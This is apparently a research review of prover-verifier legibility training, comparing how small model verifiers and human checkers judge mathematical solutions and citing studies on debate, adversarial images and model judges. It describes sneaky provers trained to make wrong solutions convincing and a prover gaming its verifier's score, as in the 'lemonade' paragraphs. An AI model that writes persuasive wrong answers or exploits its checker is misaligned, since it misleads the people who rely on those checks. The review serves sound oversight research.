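Recchia and colleagues also point out that most experiments of this kind record whether a judge reached the right verdict, but not whether the judge found the error. In the pilot study, a contractor who rejected a sneaky solution for its rambling style would have counted as catching it. Because early solutions were more often rambling or incoherent, the high accuracy at the start may overstate how well people were finding mathematical mistakes. Better writing could then explain part of the later fall in accuracy, without any change in how well people spotted false calculations.

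No later study appears to have had people judge wrong solutions from a model trained to fool a verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* lists human experiments as future work. Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers, but another model checked the defences and rejected most of them. *Critical or Compliant?* had human participants, but its errors were planted and did not come from a model trained against a checker.

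A better, fairly simple test would have new contractors judge helpful and sneaky solutions from every round in random order, in sessions of a few hours, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the contractors also marked the step they thought was wrong, researchers could tell whether they had found the flaw or only disliked the writing.

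## Why would text that suits a small model also suit a person?

In the correct solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, most of the visible change had happened by round 1. The starting model's short solution never mentions Aliya, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see where the first number comes from. The round 1 prover's solution covers Aliya, Shawna and the father in turn. For each person, it states what has to be found, repeats the relevant fact from the problem and gives the calculation, if there is one.

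The round 5 solution has the same structure with less clutter. It no longer writes each multiplication in words before writing it in symbols, and it adds a closing sentence with the father's age. The instruction to explain every step may account for much of the change up to round 1. Between rounds 1 and 5, when people's accuracy was rising, the solution in this example was only lightly edited. Solutions to harder problems may have changed more.

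### Three explanations

Small models and hurried people may have similar limits. Both may fail when a solution skips steps or makes them track several quantities, and do better when each line contains one small operation. Their situations were also similar, since the verifier outputs a score without writing out any working and the contractors had no scratch paper. If shared limits explain the effect, the verifier's size should matter. Training with a verifier that can follow big leaps doesn't reward the prover for writing small steps, while training with a weaker one should lead it to spell out more.

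Another possible explanation is that the prover's solutions stayed readable because they stayed close to human writing. Before the game began, the prover had some training on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations. During reinforcement learning, it also received a small penalty when its output probabilities moved away from those of the starting model. If this explanation is right, the verifier matters little, and any training with the same starting point and penalty should produce about equally readable text. Longer training should make the text less readable, because the prover has more opportunity to drift from human writing.

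The third possible explanation is a *hardened verifier*. An early verifier can rely on surface features that correlate with correct answers, and the prover can exploit those features. After the verifier is retrained on these exploits, it can no longer rely on those features. Eventually it has to check whether the steps are right, and the prover can raise its score only by making that easy to see, which also helps a person. If this explanation is right, people's accuracy should rise as the verifier becomes harder to fool, but not under training that leaves it easy to fool.

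Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, which favours the hardened verifier as an explanation for why people checked later solutions more accurately. The limits that people and small models share, or the solutions' closeness to human writing, could explain why the solutions were readable at all, but neither can explain the improvement by itself.

### Evidence from the training runs

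Kirchner and colleagues ran several variations of their training that bear on these explanations. They showed people solutions from only a few of them.

| Training run | Outcome | Human data reported |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute | Stable training, coherent solutions | Main study |
| Larger verifiers, up to about 1/63 | Similar course of training | None |
| Verifier with 1/10,000 | Unstable training, degenerate text | None |
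| Verifier equal to the prover | Accurate but illegible solutions | Pilot study |
| Reward for the verifier's score alone | Verifier somewhat harder to fool | Pilot study |
| Reward that puts the right kind of answer before the score | Verifier not steadily harder to fool | None |
| Models without mathematical fine-tuning | Similar course of training | None |

Training for correctness alone started from the same model, with the same small penalty for drifting from it, but the solutions still became unintelligible. Starting close to human writing and penalizing drift were therefore not enough to keep the text readable.

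Differences in the length of training don't support this explanation. Each round of the main run ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. That took more steps in later rounds because the verifier was harder to fool. The later provers therefore had more opportunity to drift from human writing, yet people checked their solutions more accurately. Kirchner and colleagues do not report how far each prover drifted, which would be a more direct measure than the number of steps.

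They also repeated the training with models that had not been fine-tuned on mathematical text, and it went similarly. They report no human test of those solutions, so this run shows only that the game between the models works without the fine-tuning. Even a human test would not have fully settled the explanation, since these models had already learned from a great deal of human writing in pre-training. Varying the penalty would be a better test. If closeness to human writing matters, a much weaker penalty should make solutions less readable, even with the same verifier.

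The models' scores and accuracy changed in much the same way during training with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixty-third of the prover's compute. Of these runs, people in the main study saw solutions only from the one with the smallest verifier.

With a verifier ten times smaller still, the prover's text became incoherent. In a published solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would define "some useful concepts", calculated that 3 times 5 is 190, and then added 300 and 190 to get 385 dollars. It still marked up its calculations as in the readable solutions, so it had kept the format of its training examples but no longer made sense. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak cannot check solutions at all.

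When the verifier was as large as the prover, training led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read, though the human data for this run come from the flawed pilot study. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which makes it harder for the verifier to become robust.

Both failures fit the shared-limits explanation, because a person's abilities may lie somewhere between those of the two verifiers. They fit the hardened-verifier explanation equally well, because the equal-sized verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds and the tiny one probably could not learn to judge correctness. Poor settings may also have caused the failures, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the training data for one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover's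 compute, and reused it for the others.

A more informative test would compare two verifiers within the working range. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers, with three different rewards, to attack verifiers of several sizes. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. People should find solutions written for the larger of these two verifiers easier to check if a verifier's resistance to attack matters more, and solutions written for the smaller one easier if the limits it shares with people matter more. Nobody has reported showing people both sets of solutions.

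Most helpful solutions in the verifier's training data are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier could score well by recognising each role's style, without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the two roles apart, and its results show when this shortcut was available.

The model's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random pair of solutions, one from each role, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The score fell from nearly 1 in the first round to about 0.5 in the last, so early verifiers could have relied on style, but later ones had little difference in style to rely on.

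At the end of training, roughly 60% of helpful solutions and 10% of sneaky ones were right. With those figures, a model that judged correctness perfectly but ignored style would score about 0.75 on this test. The very small model scored about 0.5, so it apparently could not tell right solutions from wrong ones either. It had only a small set of examples to learn from, but its failure suggests that the final solutions were not simple enough for every limited reader to check, and that a verifier needed enough capacity or practice.

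The shortcut disappeared, but the verifier did not necessarily learn to check steps. Better evidence comes from a test in which the verifier had to pick the best of several helpful solutions, half of which were correct. The same role had written all the solutions, so the verifier could not rely on style to identify the role. The solution it scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round, so the solutions may also have become easier to judge.

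In the main run, the prover received a fixed penalty for any solution that the verifier scored below average, so even the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had to be convincing. An alternative reward gave the prover the verifier's score when its answer suited its role, and a fixed low score otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but only slowly learned to be convincing. The two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

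This run used a verifier of the same size as in the main run and left out only the hardening. If the hardening explains the main result, people's accuracy should not have risen in this run. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it did, because they had already judged this training to be worse.

The pilot contractors also judged solutions from the other scheme, which had no helpful or sneaky roles, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This scheme rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. Each round ended when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier then trained on right and wrong solutions from throughout the round.

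The lack of improvement is weak evidence that the two roles are essential, even apart from the pilot's flaws. The solutions came from the ends of rounds, when the prover was mostly producing wrong answers that the verifier scored highly, so they were closer to sneaky solutions than to helpful ones. The verifier also had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, and this scheme hardened verifiers of that size less than medium-sized ones. A hardened verifier might well help people even though this run showed no benefit.

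Together, the runs rule out closeness to human writing as a sufficient explanation. They give some support to the hardened-verifier explanation, but almost all of that support comes from measurements on models. There are no human data for the comparisons that would best distinguish the hardened-verifier explanation from the shared-limits one.

### Images that fool both networks and people

Vision researchers have studied shared weaknesses in much more detail. Adversarial examples are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make a neural network misclassify them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether these changes also mislead people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once and showed them for about 63 milliseconds each to 38 people, who had to choose between two categories,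 such as cat and dog.

Any alteration might cause errors by making a picture harder to see, so as a control the researchers also added the same alteration upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. Viewers made more mistakes with the original alteration than with the flipped one. In another condition, the picture belonged to neither of the categories people could choose from, and they tended to choose the one that the alteration was meant to suggest. So the alterations carried some information that both networks and people used.

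The alterations generally did not fool people who had no time limit. This calls for caution about the main study, where people also worked under time pressure, although reading for 45 seconds is very different from glimpsing a picture. Elsayed and colleagues also designed their images to transfer, by attacking ten networks together and blurring the input to imitate the human eye, and they suspect both measures were important. A sneaky prover trains against a single verifier in each round, so its tricks could be more specific to that verifier.

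In follow-up experiments, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one picture, altered toward different categories, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. With the faintest alteration, they chose the intended version 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images. People and networks can therefore share a weakness that is much more serious for the networks.

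Veerabadran and colleagues found the bias using two very different kinds of network, and conclude that it comes from statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks learn. Something similar could happen with text, since language models learn from human writing. People and verifiers might then rely on some of the same signs of a good solution, whether or not they have similar limits on what they can follow.

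The closest parallel to a hardened verifier is a hardened network, which is trained on adversarial examples so that they no longer fool it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and hardened networks to design small alterations to photographs. The alterations from ordinary networks barely affected people. With the largest alterations from a hardened network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. The effect was similar whether people saw the image for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

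This is what we would expect if the hardened-verifier explanation is right. Once a network has learned to ignore meaningless changes, an attacker has to change features that people also use. However, some of the altered images may really resemble another animal, and if so, it is debatable whether the viewer was mistaken. By contrast, a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is still wrong however convincing it looks.

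Hardening a network does not, in general, make it judge images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that two hardened networks confidently put in different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between those categories. The networks' predictions matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

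The figures near 50% understate how often the networks agree with people. The two networks always disagreed about the image, so whichever category a person chose, exactly one of them matched it, and their average agreement had to be about 50%. A fairer figure comes from 17 other hardened networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. Hardened networks therefore have a good deal in common with people, but a deliberate search can still find many cases where they disagree. A prover that trains against a hardened verifier also does this kind of search, although it looks for high scores rather than disagreement with people.

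Other experiments show how much the result depends on the images and the question. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate how a network will label images made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and reports that the agreement fell almost to chance in better-controlled experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, often fool people too. The rate at which tricks transfer from networks to people varies even for images, so the vision results cannot predict how large the effect should be for written solutions.

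### Which models find the same text hard?

Research on reading is closer to the task of checking solutions, and in some of it small models match human readers better than large ones do. People tend to spend longer on words that are improbable in context, and a language model can estimate those probabilities. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared how well the probabilities from 17 models in three families predicted the time people spent on each word. The smallest model in each family, with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did best, and the fit worsened with every increase in size. Larger models have learned so much from their training text that they predict names and other rare words much better than people do.

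*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation for this than shared limits. Reading time mainly correlated with how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it, and the models that predicted reading time best were those whose probabilities most resembled these simple counts. Readers usually move on from a word within a quarter of a second, probably before they have fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. Small models may therefore predict people's eye movements without having similar trouble following an argument.

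When the task is to understand a sentence, larger models can match people better than small ones do. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of confusing sentence. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by a question about whether the man hunted the deer. People saw the sentence one word at a time, had five seconds to answer, and were right only 28.3% of the time on average. The order of difficulty of the seven kinds tended to be closer to the human order in larger models. The highest correlation was 0.93, though chance can strongly affect a correlation based on only seven items.

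Amouyal and colleagues also gave people and models an easier version of each sentence. People and many of the models did better on the easier versions. The difference disappeared in models that were too weak, which did badly on both versions, and in models that were too strong, which did well on both. The strength needed to reproduce the human pattern varied with the kind of sentence.

Checking a solution is more like answering a question about a sentence than moving one's eyes across it, so this study is probably the better guide to choosing a verifier. It suggests that the right size of verifier will change with the difficulty of the material, and that one suited to grade-school problems may be too weak for harder ones. It gives no reason to expect the smallest verifier that works to be the best substitute for a person.

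## How often do model checkers and human checkers agree?

Researchers have to compare the verdicts of small models and people directly to find out whether the same solutions mislead both, because reading times can't show this. Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts of students and three small language models, and they report high agreement. But when both saw only the bare answers, they agreed about as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, and this was roughly true when they also saw the written solutions.

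### Forty answers and nineteen students

Language models wrote the 40 answers to competition problems, and half were right. Each of the 19 undergraduates judged 16 answers, eight that showed only the final answer and eight that also included the model's written solution. They had up to four minutes per answer, could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more for higher accuracy. The average session took 27 minutes for 17 items, including an attention check, or about a minute and a half per item. That is twice as long as the contractors had in Kirchner and colleagues' main study, though the students' problems were harder. The students had also passed a screening test in which they judged model-written solutions and located the errors, so they were probably better checkers than most people.

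Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged all 40 answers, with and without the written solutions. They did this twice: once they gave an immediate verdict, and once they were allowed to reason first.

When the models had to answer immediately, the written solutions raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The students did slightly worse with the solutions than without them. The way the researchers chose the answers exaggerates this contrast between models and people. They picked ten answers for each combination of whether the answer was right and whether a model that saw only the answer judged it correctly when responding immediately. This put the models' starting accuracy near 50%, so almost any other way of judging was bound to look better.

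The students' 2.7-point drop is no more certain. It comes from roughly 150 verdicts with solutions and 150 without, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The solutions could have helped the students a little or hurt them.

### Agreement without shared mistakes

Zhu and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

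Chance agreement depends on how often each checker accepts an answer. Two checkers that each accept half the answers at random will agree 50% of the time.

Since accurate checkers agree often even without sharing blind spots, the useful comparison is with two checkers of the same accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = (model's accuracy × student's accuracy) + (model's error rate × student's error rate)

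When the models saw the solutions and answered immediately, the expected agreement rate is (0.848 × 0.809) + (0.152 × 0.191), or 0.715. If the models and the students each accepted about half the answers, the expected kappa is (0.715 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.43, compared with the 0.501 that Zhu and colleagues report.

The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation, using the paper's accuracies and the same assumption about acceptance rates. These columns are not in the paper.

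| What the models did | Models' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Kappa reported | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer alone, immediately | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Judged the answer alone, after reasoning | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Judged the answer and solution, immediately | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
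| Judged the answer and solution, after reasoning | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

Error consistency is a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with people. It uses the kappa formula, but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from the two checkers' accuracies. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same items.

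If the students' and the reasoning models' mistakes on the bare answers had overlapped as much as their accuracies allowed, kappa would have been 0.97 instead of 0.48.

The setup closest to checkability training had the models see the whole solution and answer immediately, since the verifier also scores solutions without writing out any reasoning. In this setup, kappa was 0.07 higher than it would be if the models' mistakes were unrelated to the students'. This difference could easily be chance, because with so few student verdicts it could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. Most of it comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a kappa of 0.53, compared with the 0.36 expected from its accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's kappa was slightly lower than expected.

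A shared tendency to accept answers can also raise kappa. Suppose two checkers both accept 95% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Their kappa is 0.40, compared with 0.36 for two equally accurate checkers without that tendency. So the study gives no firm evidence that small models and students accept the same wrong answers, though it is too small to rule out a modest overlap.

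Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed with one another, although about four of them judged each answer in each format. If the students' mistakes were unrelated, the kappa between two students would be only about 0.45 on bare answers and 0.38 on answers with solutions. The students would then have no common tendency to misjudge particular answers, and a model would match a student about as well as another student does. If the students' kappa were instead 0.7, they would share many mistakes that the models do not make.

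Raw agreement becomes even less informative as checkers improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two checkers who are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 90.5% of items. A more accurate verifier will therefore usually agree with people more often, even if it is no better at predicting which solutions mislead them.

Kirchner and colleagues could run a much larger test by having the verifier score the solutions that people judged in the main study. Their published averages are not enough to tell whether people and the verifier misjudged the same solutions.

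### Findings that rest on model checkers

For the rest of their paper, Zhu and colleagues use the three models in place of people. They measure how well written solutions help a checker with a score they call balanced verifiability. It starts from the checker's verdict on the bare answer, which sorts the answers into four groups. The score is the average of the checker's accuracy in the four groups once it sees the solutions:

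| Answers from Tulu 3.1 8B to GSM8K problems | Correct verdicts after seeing the solution |
|---|---|
| Wrong, and accepted without the solution | 65.6% |
| Wrong, and rejected without the solution | 83.0% |
| Right, and rejected without the solution | 89.7% |
| Right, and accepted without the solution | 97.4% |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.839 |

Guessing scores 0.5, as with balanced accuracy. Each group counts equally, so a checker cannot score well by being right only about easy answers. The drawback is that a group with two answers counts as much as a group with 150.

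Zhu and colleagues found that wrong answers became harder to catch after preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. They followed two models through training on four sets of questions. In all eight combinations, the checkers caught fewer wrong answers after this stage, by about 2 to 8 percentage points when the two groups of wrong answers count equally. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every solution more fluent, which removes signs of error.

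The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than the size of any single drop, because the paper's tables give different scores for the final Tulu model on GSM8K (0.839, 0.788 and 0.757), a spread larger than many of the changes the paper reports. The models also solved more problems after preference training, so the remaining wrong answers probably came from harder problems and may be harder to check however they are written.

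Zhu and colleagues also find that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. For grade-school mathematics, the finding rests on very few mistakes. Qwen3 answered 97.8% of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, leaving four or five wrong answers to divide between two groups. Some of those answers may be correct, since Vendrow and colleagues found errors in the answer keys of popular benchmarks. On the competition problems, two strong models made enough mistakes for a fairer comparison. Llama 4 Maverick, with about 19 wrong answers, had the best score of the seven models tested, and Grok 4, with about 43, did as well as the much weaker OLMo 2 7B.

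The evidence is stronger for factual questions. On the MMLU collection, Grok 4 got about 57 of 200 questions wrong. The checkers caught only 7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without a solution, and 20% of those they had rejected. For OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 48% and 84%.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger experiment, which used 15 models both to write and to check solutions to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the checkers rejected far fewer of the wrong ones but accepted only slightly more of the right ones.

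All the checkers in these experiments were models. People might show the same average trend even if they miss different solutions, but neither study tested that. The students in Zhu and colleagues' study judged a single mixed set of 40 answers, too few to compare stronger and weaker authors.

### Debates, arguments and proofs

Models and people do seem to share mistakes in some other tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides. In other sessions, the judges questioned a single copy, which argued for the right answer half the time. The researchers then repeated the sessions with models as the judges.

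After the debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed on 58% of claims, but the reported agreement was 67.9%. With 448 human sessions, this 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance. It corresponds to an error consistency of 0.24, well above any value in the study of mathematics answers. Part of the gap may come from a shared tendency to favor "true" or "false" as an answer. People and models may also have held the same mistaken beliefs about COVID-19 before the debates, in which case their shared errors would not mean that the same arguments misled them.

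With a single adviser, agreement was 52.2%, barely better than a coin toss. This setup is closer to checking a solution, because the judge hears an argument for one answer and has to decide whether to believe it. The comparison is loose, though, because judges asked their own questions and so did not all read the same text.

Rahman and colleagues also had each model judge imitate one of the participants by giving it that person's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. With a single adviser, this raised agreement to 64.7%. In debates, it made the models more accurate than people, at 77% to 79%, but agreement stayed at about 66%.

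Text can appear to help people while hurting a small model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on short written debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

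The study recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, while Gemma's training data probably included many of the facts. If the debates had confused everyone into guessing, people's scores would have risen to 50% and Gemma's would have fallen to 50%. People finished above 50%, but with about 100 people in each part of the study, their final score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 85% to 90%, so not every model's score fell.

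Models are poor at predicting whether an argument will persuade a particular person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the original poster. Kappa between the models' judgments and the posters' ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, and the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. People were more open to replies that brought in new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. But these judgments are about persuasion, which has no correct answer to check against, and the study does not report how well another person would have predicted the poster's reaction.

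People and models can differ over which bad arguments look best. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), both rated the logic of arguments that contained common fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while models gave their highest ratings to appeals to nature and tradition.

Using several models as checkers will not remove the differences between model and human checkers if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

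Marking is closer to checking mathematics, and some studies of it report how well people agree with each other. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a graduate and an undergraduate assistant gave student proofs the same mark for solution quality 86.7% of the time, while the graduate assistant and a model did so 67.3% of the time. On one later part of a problem, the two assistants agreed 93.3% of the time, but each agreed with the model only 33.3% of the time. The model often found the mistakes but marked them more harshly. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), model judges of university-level proofs tended to do the opposite, noticing fatal errors but still giving generous marks. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), models' marks for real students' work were further from the original marks than a second human marker's were.

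Much of this disagreement is about how serious a mistake is, which would matter less if the models only had to decide whether a solution was right. Models can also agree well with people on a narrow task with clear instructions. On identifying flaws in models' reasoning, *RFEval* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.700 between two people and 0.703 between a person and a model.

### What a stand-in has to get right

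How closely a model has to match people depends on what it is used for. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, distinguish two uses in research. A model that only picks out promising conditions for a human study has to rank them as people would. A model that replaces the human study also has to reproduce the size of the differences between conditions and the starting level.

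In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B would have passed the weaker of these tests and failed the stronger one. It was right 70.7% of the time after debates, almost the same as people, but only about 52% of the time with a single adviser, compared with 60% for people. Its results ranked debate above the single adviser, as people's did, but showed an advantage almost twice as large.

A model used for evaluation can get the average rating right even when it disagrees with people on individual solutions, if it is too lenient on some and too strict on others. Researchers can also correct the average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every item and people rate a subsample, then using the human ratings to adjust the overall estimate. It recommends collecting more of them for the kinds of item where the model predicts human ratings poorly.

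Training requires a different kind of agreement, because the prover learns from the verifier's scores on individual solutions. The verifier has to rank solutions roughly by how easily people can judge them correctly, with the easiest at the top. The exact scores matter less, since a verifier that scores every solution too low by the same amount still rewards the right changes.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges and found that the scores of 36 correlated strongly with human ratings. Of those 36, 27 also had a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, in the human range. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Correlation is more relevant to training because a judge with a high correlation ranks answers much as people do, even if it is too harsh or too generous. But both statistics were measured on a fixed sample of answers, so they may not hold once training changes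 the answers.

Suppose a verifier and a person agree on 95 of 100 wrong solutions, and the verifier accepts the other five although anyone would reject them. Those five change the false acceptance rate by five percentage points in an evaluation, but during training a sneaky prover earns reward for writing more solutions like them, and they may soon make up most of its output. Something like this happened when Kirchner and colleagues' early prover received a high score for writing paragraphs about the meaning of "lemonade". Carro and colleagues cite another case, in which training against a weaker model judge made debaters better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. The ranking therefore has to hold for the text the prover writes after learning what scores well, whether the stand-in for human checkers is a model or, for code, a set of automated tests.

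Retraining the verifier between rounds closes some of these gaps, but it uses the answer key and no human verdicts. It trains the verifier to judge solutions correctly, not to have difficulty with the same solutions people do. With enough retraining, the verifier could become a worse stand-in for people, because one that can follow any correct solution wouldn't reward the prover for writing clearly.

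Human ratings are not necessarily a sound standard either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that researchers often collect them inconsistently, so a model's agreement with them may not mean much. In checkability research, though, the model stands in for human checkers, so it has to predict their mistakes too. If hurried readers reliably accept a certain kind of wrong solution, a verifier that correctly rejects it will mispredict what those readers do.

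Developers could check the ranking during training by having people judge a small random sample of solutions from every round. Agreement on the starting model's solutions would not be enough, because the prover has not yet learned to write for the verifier.

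## Have later studies found that what helps a weak model also helps a reader?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human test in Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 paper, in mathematics or any other subject. Zhang and colleagues reviewed this kind of training in September 2026, and that paper was still their only source for its benefit to people.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* partly replicates the original training game, using small open models and no human readers. As in the original, the helpful prover eventually became less accurate. The game ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer get the verifier to score its wrong solutions as highly as the helpful prover's solutions. The setup differed from the original in several ways. For example, the sneaky prover received the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve a problem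 to know which answer to avoid.

Other recent studies measure either how well weak models can use a text or how people respond to different kinds of text. None of them had people check solutions that a model had learned to write for a weak reader.

### Weak models as the only readers

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a translator rewrites a solver's finished solutions. It kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems.

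But the solver was wrong on 43% of those problems, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to write a justification for it. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator is then rewarded for the same thing as the sneaky translator, which is making the verifier accept a wrong answer. The reward in the experiments weakens this incentive without removing it. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier scores above average loses reward in proportion to its score, but one that scores below average loses a fixed amount, which is always more. The reward is therefore highest for a score just above average, so the translator has no incentive to make the solver's mistakes easy to see, even though a reader checking the answer needs to see them.

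The evidence that the translations became more legible comes from training curves and sample outputs. The paper gives no figure for the verifier's accuracy on the final translations and reports no test with human readers. A preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size produced only limited visible improvement, which fits the earlier sign that a verifier can be too weak to be useful.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured the legibility of existing models' reasoning instead of training a model to write differently. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) by having twelve open models each answer 7,033 questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests.

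The researchers then cut traces short and had a weaker model continue them, using only questions that all the stronger models had answered correctly. *Transfer utility* is the weaker model's average accuracy over many cuts, from near the beginning of the trace to the end. A trace scores well if a weak model can reach the right answer after seeing only a small part of it. A second measure shows whether the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread out or bunched together, as they would be if every trace revealed the answer in its first step.

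GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which the best-performing models write the least useful traces for weaker ones. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third in transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the overall rankings of the twelve models give only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

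A weak model may be able to continue a trace without being able to check it. To see whether the two abilities are connected, Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether complete traces were right. Some of the wrong traces contained natural mistakes, and others contained mistakes that a larger model had planted. The table shows the rank correlation between transfer utility and the performance of one small model, Phi-3-Mini, on traces with planted mistakes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

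| Subject | Correlation with the share of flagged traces that were really wrong | Correlation with the share of wrong traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Law-school admission tests | 0.82 | −0.32 |

On the law-school questions, the −0.32 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces with high transfer utility but was no better at catching mistakes. On the science questions, the connection between transfer utility and false alarms disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. They suggest that the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check those traces at all.

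The researchers also used Phi-3-Mini as one of the two weak models for measuring transfer utility. Even for a single model, then, being able to build on a piece of reasoning is different from being able to find its mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that legibility could differ for them.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) used a similar test to compare two kinds of training. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having the models imitate worked solutions. Three other small models then saw the first part of each new solution, without the problem, and guessed which answer it would reach.

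For two of the three trained models, training that rewarded correct answers produced solutions harder to follow than training by imitation did. The two methods made almost no difference for the third, which could already solve many of the problems before training. This supports Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training only for correctness makes solutions less legible, at least to models, and suggests the loss is greatest when a model has to learn something new.

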